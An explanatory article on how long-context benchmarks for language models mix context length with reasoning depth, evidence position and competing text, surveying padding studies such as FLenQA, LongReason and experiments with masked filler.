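# Separating reasoning ability from context length in evaluations of large language models

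## What a score on a long input mixes together

Large language models answer questions about text they are given, such as a contract, a novel, a year of e-mail or the source code of a program. A model reads and writes in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of a word. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next token, including what it has already written. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts as context. The leading models of 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Vals AI (2026) lists one million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives 1,050,000 for the OpenAI model of that name.

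The context window limits how much text a model can read. To measure how well the model uses that text, developers use long-context benchmarks, which are sets of questions about long texts. Scores usually fall as the texts get longer, but length may not be the only cause, because long texts and the questions people write about them tend to differ from short ones in other ways too. A wrong answer may come from the reasoning the question requires, the amount of text, or the content of the text.

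### Two facts and a question

If a prompt of about thirty tokens says *The boathouse key is in the blue tin* and *The blue tin is on the kitchen shelf*, then asks which room the key is in, any current model will answer that it is in the kitchen. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) introduced FLenQA, a benchmark built from similar two-fact questions.

If the first sentence is in chapter 3 of a novel, the second is in chapter 30, and the same question comes after the last page, the model has to find the two sentences among perhaps 150,000 tokens. The two sentences are the evidence, the part of the context that the answer needs, and the rest of the novel is filler. Finding and reproducing evidence is retrieval. The model must then draw the conclusion, and it could quote both sentences correctly and still name the wrong room. The two steps are also hard to separate here,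 because the question never mentions a tin, so the model has to find the first sentence before it can work out what else to look for.

The novel might also contain a sentence about a boat key kept in a green tin in the hall. That sentence is competing text, which is filler that resembles the evidence closely enough for a model to confuse the two. One such sentence could lower the model's score more than a hundred pages about the weather would.

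Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. The question about the room has depth two, while "What is the boathouse key in?" has depth one, although the book is the same. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) defines depth precisely by drawing each solution as a graph of lookups and inferences and counting the steps on its longest path. In its example, which asks which of two films came out first, the two release years are separate lookups at depth one, and comparing them adds a second step, so the depth is two. Adding more films would require more searching but would not lengthen the chain. This measure ignores how hard each step is, and depth can be hard to determine in practice. When Qin and colleagues had two language models draw the graphs for 6,550 questions, the models arrived at the same depth for 65.6%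 of them.

### One published score, taken apart

OpenAI reported results on a test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) when it announced its new model *GPT-6 Astra* in 2026. The test consists of long artificial conversations in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing. One request, such as one for a poem about tapirs, occurs eight times and gets a different poem each time. At the end, the model must output a code given in the question, followed by a word-for-word copy of one of the poems, such as the third. The grader measures how closely the output matches the correct text, so the score is an average similarity, which differs slightly from the share of questions answered correctly.

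| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" with this result. That is fair for the task as it stands. A perfect score means that no component of the task can be failing badly. A score of 73.8% is much harder to interpret, because it doesn't show where GPT-5.6 Sol lost the other 26 points.

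The model may have failed to find all eight requests. It may have found them and miscounted, which is a failure to combine evidence, though counting to eight takes little reasoning. It may have begun copying the third poem and switched to the fifth partway through, since the test includes the seven other poems as competing text. Or the length itself may have caused the error, in which case the model would have copied the same poem correctly from a shorter conversation.

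Some possible causes of a low score have little to do with reading. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning tokens count against a limit. For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList gives a maximum of 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 tokens for a single answer. A model that copies out every candidate poem before choosing one could reach such a limit before giving an answer, and the grader would treat this like any other failure. A model that picks the right poem but omits the code at the start of its answer also loses the credit. OpenAI reports the best score at any setting of reasoning effort, so the table doesn't show how much the scores depended on the amount of reasoning each model could do.

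Memory of training data, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI has put MRCR conversations online, so later models may be trained on them. The problem is more serious for questions about famous novels or published company accounts, which a model may be able to answer without the text.

The task is the same in both columns and only the conversation gets longer, so the 17.7 points GPT-5.6 Sol lost between them are better evidence about length than either score alone. The drop still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer conversation also contains more competing text: poems on other subjects and writing about tapirs in other forms.

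### The length-by-depth table

Let A(L, d) be a model's accuracy on questions of reasoning depth d about contexts of length L, with everything else held constant, including the kind of filler, the position of the evidence, the room for reasoning tokens, and the chance of knowing the answer beforehand. An ideal test would fill in a table of A(L, d) with a row for each depth and a column for each length. The difference between two cells in the same row, A(L₁, d) − A(L₂, d), where L₂ is the longer text, is the accuracy lost to added length at a fixed depth. Differences within a column likewise show the accuracy lost to added depth at a fixed length.

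Suppose, for example, that a model gets each step of a reasoning chain right 99% of the time in a short text and 95% of the time in a long one. If errors are independent and a single error makes the final answer wrong, the model's accuracy on a chain of d steps is 0.99^d in the short text and 0.95^d in the long one.

| Reasoning depth | Short text | Long text | Cost of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
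| 4 | 96% | 81% | 15 points |
| 8 | 92% | 66% | 26 points |

Suppose a tester has only two of these cells, a difficult reasoning test on short texts, at 92%, and an easy search test on long texts, at 95%. The tester would conclude that length does no harm, or even helps. This comparison is confounded because difficulty and length changed together, and the tester attributes their combined effect to length alone. Levy and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier work on long inputs, in which the tasks changed along with the length, so a lower score could be due to a harder task.

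The last column of the table shows an interaction, meaning that the number of points lost to length depends on the depth. The loss is 4 points at depth one and 26 at depth eight, so the interaction between them is 22 points. When there is an interaction, no single number describes how much length hurts the model, and a tester who measured only the top row would badly underestimate the loss at greater depths. However, an interaction in percentage points does not prove that long texts make a model worse at reasoning. In this example the long text does the same damage to every step, and the gap widens only because small losses compound over more steps. The model may simply be failing to find things several times in a row.

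Published scores sometimes fill part of the table. GraphWalks, another test from OpenAI, presents a network as a long list of connections between meaningless codes. Its Parents questions ask which codes point directly to a given one. Its breadth-first search (BFS) questions ask which codes lie a certain number of steps from a starting code, so each step depends on the codes found in the previous one. The test is scored with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong codes. Agentpedia reproduces results for two Claude models from a system card (the technical report accompanying a release) that Anthropic published in June 2026. According to jc-aiwiki, the figures for Mythos 5 average five trials at maximum effort.

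| Model and question type | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Parents | – | 97.5 |
| Mythos 5, BFS | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Opus 4.8, Parents | – | 83.3 |
| Opus 4.8, BFS | 85.9 | 68.1 |

Roughly quadrupling the length of the BFS questions lowered Mythos 5's score by 11.7 points, while switching from Parents to BFS at a million tokens lowered it by 18.1. For Opus 4.8, length had the larger effect, lowering the score by 17.8 points, compared with 15.2 for the type of question. A single long-context score would not have shown this difference between the two models.

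The blank cells can still be bounded because no score can exceed 100. Mythos 5 therefore lost at most 2.5 points on Parents questions over the same increase in length, compared with 11.7 on BFS questions. This implies an interaction of at least 9 points between question type and length. It is less certain that the interaction comes from depth. A BFS question needs more of the list than a Parents question does and gives a model more chances to miss a connection, so the two types differ in the amount of evidence as well as in the length of the chain.

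### Why most of the table stays empty

In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted existing benchmarks by context length and reasoning complexity. The reasoning benchmarks had very short contexts, the long-context benchmarks mostly required simple reasoning, and almost none combined long contexts with complex reasoning. Even among short problems, the number falls quickly as complexity rises. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, most of the roughly 1,300 test questions need three or four operations, and only 26 need exactly eight.

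The long column is biased for historical reasons. In 2023 Greg Kamradt popularised the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one unrelated sentence in a collection of essays and asks the model to repeat what that sentence says. The test is easy to run and grade, and it can be extended to any length. Kamradt varied the length of the text and the position of the hidden sentence, so his results cover a single row of the table, depth one, in detail.

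Hsieh and colleagues published RULER in 2024 to widen this. Its thirteen tasks include finding several needles among decoys, identifying the most frequent words in a list, answering questions with irrelevant documents mixed in, and variable tracking, in which the model follows a chain of assignments (X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, and so on). Its best-known finding, as Qin and colleagues summarise it, is that the length at which most models still performed acceptably rarely exceeded half of what their makers claimed. That finding depends on the pass mark and concerns the models of 2024. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores show how much retrieval has improved since.

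Most RULER tasks are still retrieval. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on an 8,192-token variable-tracking task, first with the full text and then with only 2,048 tokens picked out by a search program. The model scored 100% with the full text. With the excerpts, it scored 82.4% when the program searched once and 98.4% when the program could search repeatedly. Repeated searching could thus remove three quarters of the text with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the filler added little difficulty.

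Filling the long, deep cells with natural material is laborious because someone has to write questions that need many dependent steps across a long document, verify the answers, and mark the evidence. Qin and colleagues started from 323,040 questions in 26 existing collections and kept 6,550, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Although they looked for questions that combine evidence, 35% of those they kept had a depth of only one.

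Developers have turned to realistic work, which is long and requires deep reasoning, but its scores again mix the effect of length with other sources of difficulty. The long-context chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains one test, ProgramBench, in which the model receives a finished program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves identically. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. These scores are good evidence of how well a model does this work but poor evidence of how length affects it, because nobody sets the length. Contexts ranged up to a million tokens depending on how each attempt went, and a model that struggles may well write more, lengthening its own context.

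### What follows for choosing or improving a model

One of the abilities behind these scores can improve while another declines. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that the MRCR score at one million tokens fell from 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.2% for its successor, 4.7, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. A law firm searching a huge archive would have had reason to prefer 4.6, and a software company fixing bugs would have had reason to prefer 4.7.

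The remedies differ as well. If a model fails to find evidence, a search program can find it and pass on only the relevant passages. This also helps when length itself is the problem, because the model reads less. OpenAI has moved in that direction with its programming tool Codex, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search earlier work that no longer fits in the context window. Neither measure does much for a model that has the right sentences but draws the wrong conclusion. That model needs more room for reasoning tokens or better training in reasoning, and training it on longer documents would address the wrong problem. If competing text is the problem, the input needs to be cleaned by removing outdated drafts and near-duplicates. If answers break off at the output limit, changing a single setting may fix it, and if the model already knew the answers, the test needs replacing.

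## Adding irrelevant text to a fixed problem

The most direct way to measure the effect of length is a padding design, which adds irrelevant text to a problem that the model can already solve. In the example of the boathouse key, a tester first asks the question with only its two sentences, then with 1,000 tokens of prose about the weather added, then with 2,000, and so on. The tester compares the score at each greater length with the base score, which is the score on the short version. The facts, the question and the correct answer stay the same, so the reasoning depth does too, and the scores fill one row of the length-by-depth table. Because each problem is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between problems cannot be mistaken for an effect of length.

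Adding irrelevant text to a fixed problem measures the effect of one kind of filler, in one arrangement, on one set of problems, which is narrower than "the effect of length". Suppose a problem has two facts followed by a question, with g₀ filler tokens before the first fact, g₁ between the facts, and g₂ between the second fact and the question. If the facts and question have a combined length of E tokens, the total length is L = E + g₀ + g₁ + g₂. To increase L without changing E, a tester must increase at least one of the gaps, though they can choose which. This moves the facts further from the start of the text, from each other, or from the question.

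### How FLenQA works

Levy and colleagues built FLenQA on this design in 2024, and most later padding tests follow its rules. A model should be able to answer each question only by using two facts together. Many long tasks don't require this. For instance, a model can summarise a report by condensing one passage at a time, without reasoning across the whole. The facts must also be new to the model, because earlier studies found that models could answer supposedly multi-fact questions with some of the facts missing.

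To isolate the effect of length, testers must also keep the evidence identical at every length, use filler that does not contradict or interfere with it, and control where each fact appears. Each paragraph must read as coherent text, since users rarely submit strings of unrelated sentences.

FLenQA has three tasks, all with true/false questions. In the first, the model might read that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker and that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, and it must decide whether Samantha is younger than Julian. In the second, the model reads that a person is in a named room, along with a description of the room, and must decide whether the person is in a room with a given feature, such as a marble floor. In the third, the model reads a rule and two facts and must decide whether a statement follows from them.

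Each task has 100 base problems, with equal numbers of true and false answers. Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information, and checked the results by hand. Each problem's two paragraphs make up its shortest version, of about 250 tokens. Filler extends it to about 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

The two paragraphs stand together at the start, in the middle or at the end, or else apart, with random amounts of filler before, between and after them. The filler comes from one of three sources:

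- copies of the two evidence paragraphs themselves, in alternation;
- similar paragraphs from other problems of the same task, excluding any that mention the same people or things;
- continuous text from a collection of books.

Filling the prompt with copies of the evidence is a useful control. The model doesn't have to find the evidence or ignore irrelevant text, so if accuracy still falls, neither failed retrieval nor distraction easily explains the drop.

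### What happened to the models of 2024

Levy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Mean accuracy fell from 0.92 on the shortest version of the task to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, a length far below the models' input limits. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so these scores don't describe current ones.

The fall is larger than it looks, because random guessing scores 0.5 on true/false questions. If a model solves a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is A = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2A − 1. By this estimate, the models solved 84% of the questions in the short version and 36% at 3,000 tokens. The second figure is probably somewhat too low, because some models did not choose true or false, more often as the text got longer, and the grading counted this as an error.

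Accuracy also fell with length when the filler was only copies of the evidence, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than with irrelevant filler. This result is the study's best evidence that length by itself reduces accuracy somewhat. It is not conclusive, because a prompt that repeats the same two paragraphs a dozen times is unusual, and that may also have affected accuracy.

With irrelevant filler, most models did better when the two paragraphs with the relevant facts were adjacent, and often did best when both came last. Performance dropped sharply when filler separated them. A 3,000-token prompt contains about 2,750 tokens of filler, so if the three gaps get equal shares on average, the facts are about 900 tokens apart. Part of the loss here may therefore come from evidence dispersion, the scattering of the evidence through the text. Levy and colleagues did not vary the distance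 between the facts separately from the length, which they list as a limitation.

In most models, book text hurt performance more than similar paragraphs did. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a model should find a passage from a novel easier to ignore. The kind of filler therefore affects the results. Whether any filler is neutral, even whitespace, is a separate question.

The wrong answers changed in character as the prompts grew:

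- Some models replied that the text did not contain enough information, although the instructions required a choice between true and false.
- Some drifted towards answering "false".
- When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, most models became more likely to give the answer first and the steps afterwards. The odds of an error were about 3.6 times as high in such cases.
- The written steps left out needed facts more often, and here the odds of an error were about 3.1 times as high.

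The odds describe associations, and a difficult prompt could cause both the disordered reasoning and the error. The drift towards "false" plausibly comes from failed retrieval, since a model that misses one of the facts has no grounds for answering "true". This drift makes the balance of correct answers in a test important. A model that always answers "false" scores 50% on FLenQA, but it would score 70% on a test where 70% of the correct answers were "false". On such a test, a drift towards "false" could hide a real loss of ability, which separate scores for true and false questions would reveal.

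Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in most models, but by roughly the same amount at every length, so it did not close the gap between short and long inputs. The benefit grew with text length only for GPT-4.

Models trained to reason at length did much better a year later. In Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the conventional models Phi-4 and GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 90.8% on the 3,000-token questions, while the reasoning models o3-mini and Phi-4-reasoning scored 96.8% and 97.7%. The position of the evidence did not affect the reasoning models' scores.

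That is real progress on this task, but it leaves little for FLenQA to measure. A model that scores 97.7% on the long version can have lost at most 2.3 points to the filler. Questions of depth two in texts of 3,000 tokens are a weak test for a model with a million-token window. Such a model might lose many more points on a longer chain of reasoning, where small losses at each step compound.

### LongReason: more steps and more filler

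*LongReason* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) padded harder problems to 128,000 tokens. The test has 794 multiple-choice questions: 347 on logic, 280 on reading comprehension and 167 mathematical word problems. Solutions take at least two steps and 4.47 on average. This count includes steps that do not depend on one another, so the average reasoning depth may be lower.

Annotators found short questions online and reworded them with the help of a language model, so that the tested models would be less likely to know them. GPT-4o then split each question into a background and a final inquiry, and rewrote the background as several independent passages with one piece of information in each. After both steps, it checked that the meaning was unchanged. Ling and colleagues scattered these passages at random among unrelated ones from the Pile, a large public text collection. A language model had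 also rewritten the unrelated passages, so that the relevant ones would not stand out by their style.

This produces two short versions of each question, the original and the rewritten one. The table gives accuracy for five of the 21 models, all from 2024.

| Model | Original | Rewritten, no filler | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4% | 84.1% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
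| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 85.6% | 77.3% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 78.2% | 73.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89.2% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 74.3% | 68.2% | 48.3% |

GPT-4o's score fell 17 points between the original questions and the longest version. Rewriting the questions lowered it by almost 5 points before any filler was added. Padding them to 8,000 tokens lowered it by another 8, and the remaining 120,000 tokens by only 4. The rewritten version without filler is the right baseline, because a comparison with the original questions would attribute the loss from rewriting to length.

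Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 6 points by 8,000 tokens and no more after that. This suggests that its difficulty came much more from having to pick scattered evidence out of other text than from the amount of that text. Llama 3.1 70B also lost 6 points by 8,000 tokens, but it lost another 20 by 128,000. Testing at only one padded length could not have revealed this difference.

Ling and colleagues also read 20 of Gemini's wrong answers at 128,000 tokens. Only three left out necessary information, and the other 17 were reasoning errors. In one, the model correctly listed how several students' test scores compared but then named the wrong student as the highest, although it had solved the short version. This suggests that long texts damage reasoning even when retrieval succeeds. The model may reason less when the text is long, an effect that *Reasoning Shift* (2026) examined by placing 64,000 tokens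 of Shakespeare before a problem.

However, the sample does not establish this. Gemini got about 16% of the rewritten questions wrong with no filler, compared with 21% at 128,000 tokens. Up to three quarters of its errors on the long version may therefore be ones it would have made without the filler. A better sample would include only questions that the model answered correctly in the rewritten short version and wrongly in the long one.

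Moving the final question from the end of the prompt to the beginning, while keeping the length and evidence the same, changed some scores more than adding filler had. At 128,000 tokens, it lowered Gemini's accuracy from 78.8% to 66.7% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 66.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed.

### Where the evidence stands

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of position, is older than either benchmark. It used 2,655 real Google queries, each with an answer in one short Wikipedia passage. The researchers placed that passage among 9, 19 or 29 others that a search program had rated as relevant but that did not contain the answer, then varied only its position in the list.

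Accuracy was highest when the right passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the difference could exceed 20 points. The model scored 88.3% when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received no passages and had to rely on memory. With the right passage in the middle of 20 or 30, its worst scores were lower than its score with no passages.

The effect of position has become much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 20 documents, five positions and newer models. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per position, 2.1 points is about ten questions. Most models still showed a faint U-shape, and the DeepSeek models' curves became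 flatter when they reasoned before answering. Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from easier filler, because Li and colleagues drew their other documents at random, whereas Liu and colleagues chose passages that closely matched the query.

The shape of the curve also depends on input length. *HELMET* (2024) extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with evidence near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start, unlike in a U-shaped curve. A tester therefore cannot measure the position effect in a short prompt and use it to correct scores from a long one.

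The alternative is to vary position and length separately. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) did this by moving the correct passage through a list of 20 documents, then keeping it first while changing the number of documents. Position had the larger effect, but the test used only 40 questions and one small model, so the result is tentative.

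*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in a larger experiment. The researchers placed school arithmetic problems from GSM8K in the middle or at the end of prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition. The table shows results for three of the nine models they tested, with other arithmetic problems and their worked solutions as filler.

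| Model and position of the problem | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash, end | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash, middle | 84% | 74% | 8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, end | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, middle | 90% | 84% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, end | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, middle | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Testing MiMo-v2-Flash only with the problem last would suggest that length does no harm up to 64,000 tokens, while testing it only with the problem in the middle would show a collapse. Both measurements would be correct, but neither alone would describe the effect of length on this model. Averaging over positions would give about 52% at 64,000 tokens, a score the model doesn't achieve in either position.

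At 8,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end. All nine models then scored within 4 points of their scores for the end position, so the collapse does not mean that the model could no longer do the arithmetic.

The drop in performance came from position, length and competing text in combination. This experiment moved the entire problem, including its question, so the model had to work out which of many similar problems to solve. When the filler was encyclopedia and news prose, MiMo-v2-Flash did about as well with the problem in the middle as at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. With the same kind of filler and at the same length, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 30 points when the problem was in the middle.

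### Padding as a check on other explanations

Researchers also use padding to test whether length causes an effect that they attribute to something else. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to pick the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error from a list of Korean sentences, and extended the list from 4 sentences to 100. On the harder lists, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 92.6% to 21.2% for HyperCLOVA X Think, a Korean model. Lee and Son attributed the drop to the number of similar candidates, but the average prompt had also grown from 285 tokens to 3,084.

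To check, they left the lists unchanged and added one of four kinds of padding: Korean prose about astronomy, an English version of it, rows of symbols, or a numbered list of meaningless sentences. They placed each kind either before or after the task, making eight conditions. Padding lengthened the harder four-sentence prompts to about 1,900 to 2,700 tokens, most of the way to the length of the unpadded 100-sentence prompts.

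For three of the five models, no kind of padding lowered accuracy on 100 sentences by more than 5 points, even in its worse position. Increasing the number of harder sentences from 4 to 100 had lowered the same models' accuracy by 13 to 32 points. Length is therefore unlikely to explain most of that loss.

Lee and Son summarise the check with the spread, the difference between the most and least harmful padding. The spread is not enough by itself, because it would be zero if padding lowered the score by 30 points in all eight conditions. They also report the changes from the unpadded score, which are better evidence. Another limitation is that the control matches the total length but not the distances between the candidates the model has to compare. Padding before or after the list keeps the candidates close together, while a list of 100 sentences spreads them over about 3,000 tokens.

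HyperCLOVA X Think was the main exception. On the easier lists of 100 sentences, English padding lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 64.9% according to one of Lee and Son's figures, and by 48 points according to another, which uses the worse of the two positions. Korean prose lowered it by at most 9 points, even though those prompts were longer. The padding's content seems to have affected the model more than its length did.

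Similar controls now appear in research that has little to do with long texts. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) used longer versions of arithmetic problems for comparison, after first confirming that padding changed accuracy by only 0.4 points when models answered directly and 1.6 points when they reasoned first. *TEMPER* (2026) studied the effect of rewriting mathematical problems in emotional language, which usually makes them longer. Emotional rewrites lowered accuracy, while neutral rewrites of the same length lowered it very little. In 234 combinations of problem and emotion, a model failed even though the rewrite was shorter than the original, so added length could not have caused the error.

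## Why no filler is neutral

A padding design measures the effect of length only if the filler does nothing except take up room. FLenQA's fillers already gave reason for doubt, since book text and copies of the evidence lowered accuracy by different amounts at the same length. Two later studies reached opposite conclusions about how much harm remains once the filler's content is out of the way. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, concluded that length does harm by itself. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, concluded that in retrieval nearly all the harm comes from what the added text contains. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of *Lost in the Middle*.)

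### Perfect recital, worse answers

Du and colleagues tried to make retrieval as easy as possible. Each prompt began with all the evidence in one block, continued with filler from the essays of the investor Paul Graham, and ended with the question. They used four tasks:

- VarSum, which gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three;
- GSM8K arithmetic problems, with solution steps included in the evidence;
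- MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

In a separate run, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, it copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as without filler. But its accuracy in answering the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the share of questions the model could answer without guessing fell from about 51% to 19%.

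This is the cleanest result in the study, because retrieval also got worse in other tests. On VarSum, Llama's accuracy fell by 85 points, but its recital score also fell by 17. Mistral-7B, the other open model, lost 28.9 points of recital on MMLU at 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of its context window.

Even the clean result is limited, because the model recited the question in one run and answered it in another. On MMLU, the model had to give the number of the correct option immediately, without any reasoning tokens. A model that can copy a question when told to may still not use it in the single step in which it picks an option. The recital test therefore shows that the model could retrieve the evidence, but not that it used the evidence to answer.

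### Spaces and masked tokens

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with spaces instead. They then put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, which prevents the model from attending to those tokens but leaves the positions of the other tokens unchanged. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

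| Task (score without filler) | Essays between evidence and question | Spaces between them | Spaces before both | Masked tokens between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum (96–97%) | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K (86–88%) | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU (63%) | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (57%) | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Scores fell in every arrangement. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced the drop on VarSum from 48 points to 20, so more than half of that drop came from the distance between the evidence and the question. The same move barely changed the drop on MMLU.

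Llama lost 19.6 points on GSM8K with masked filler (last column), compared with 12.3 with visible essays and 7.0 with visible spaces. This is odd, because masking hides the filler and so should remove any distraction. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences are unreliable, but this one is large enough to suggest that masking itself does some harm.

Three larger commercial models mostly lost much less accuracy with 30,000 tokens of spaces. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on VarSum. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude lost only 6.0 points on GSM8K, but its MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%. That is well below chance, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form.

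Another Claude result is probably a mistake. The results table for these models gives Claude identical figures on VarSum and HumanEval: 90.2% without filler, then losses of 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 90.2% corresponds to 148 correct answers. All the other models' VarSum scores are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 problems. The figures therefore seem to belong to HumanEval, and the VarSum row is best ignored. The table also labels the model Claude 3.5, while the text names Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

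Du and colleagues also proposed a remedy. The model copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a fresh prompt containing only the copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks at 32,000 tokens, it raised GPT-4o's score from 68.4% to 72.4%.

A fresh prompt removes the filler's content, the distance and the length all at once, so the remedy works whichever of them caused the problem, and its success is little evidence about length. Mistral's score also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove, so part of the gain came from something else. The method also depends on accurate copying. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because those models often failed to retrieve the right documents and then scored lower than when they answered directly.

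### The same positions with different text

Liu kept the length and the position of the evidence fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The evidence was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the question asked for the river's code. The filler took one of three forms:

- neutral text, which was random numbers, random words or one sentence repeated;
- competing text, which was more sentences of the form "The secret code of the … is …";
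- masked text, which was neutral text hidden from the model.

The five open models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, were all smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. Liu ran the longest tests, at 32,000 tokens, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its accuracy was 96–99% with visible neutral text and 48–54% with the same text masked. When the filler was random numbers, masking it lowered accuracy by 46 points. With competing text, accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

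The model's probabilities for the correct code show the same order. With visible numbers as filler, the median probability was 99.6% of its value without filler. With the numbers masked it was 30%, and with competing text it was below 1%.

Masking probably does harm because of how models keep track of position. Most open models rotate the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on its position, so that a comparison between two tokens reflects the distance between them. In the ordinary text used for training, a sentence 15,000 positions back always has 15,000 tokens after it. Masking hides those tokens but keeps the distance, which never happens in training. The model may fail because of this gap, which long visible text doesn't have. However, masking did much less harm to Qwen2.5-0.5B.

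The competing text is flawed too, because Liu drew its nouns at random from a list of 51 and some sentences gave the river a different code. At 32,000 tokens, the text contained about 50 of these contradictions on average. Nothing marks one code as the right one, so even a perfect reader could not answer reliably.

In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, Liu could separate the effect of filler that contradicts the evidence from the effect of filler that only resembles it. Accuracy was 97–100% when no sentence contradicted the evidence and 25–52% when at least one did. Sentences about other nouns barely lowered accuracy. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu could not measure the effect of resemblance alone at those lengths.

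Other experiments suggest that filler resembling the evidence can lower accuracy even when it doesn't contradict the evidence. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, records in the same format as the evidence but about other people or things lowered accuracy at a fixed length of about 20,000 tokens, even when the names had little in common. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) replaced the passages that a search program ranked highest with lower-ranked ones from the same collection. Accuracy partly recovered, although none of the passages contained the answer and their number and length hardly changed.

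### Where the two studies really disagree

Du and colleagues found that Llama could copy an MMLU problem as well with 30,000 tokens of essays as without them. Liu found that a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could still retrieve a code from 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Both results support the view that models can retrieve plainly marked evidence despite a lot of unrelated filler. The papers disagree about tasks that require more than retrieval, for which Liu has much less evidence.

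Liu repeated the masked MMLU test with two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which also lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. The only comparison of visible and masked filler on MMLU used Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4,096 tokens.

| Filler on MMLU, 4,096 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces, visible | 36.0% |

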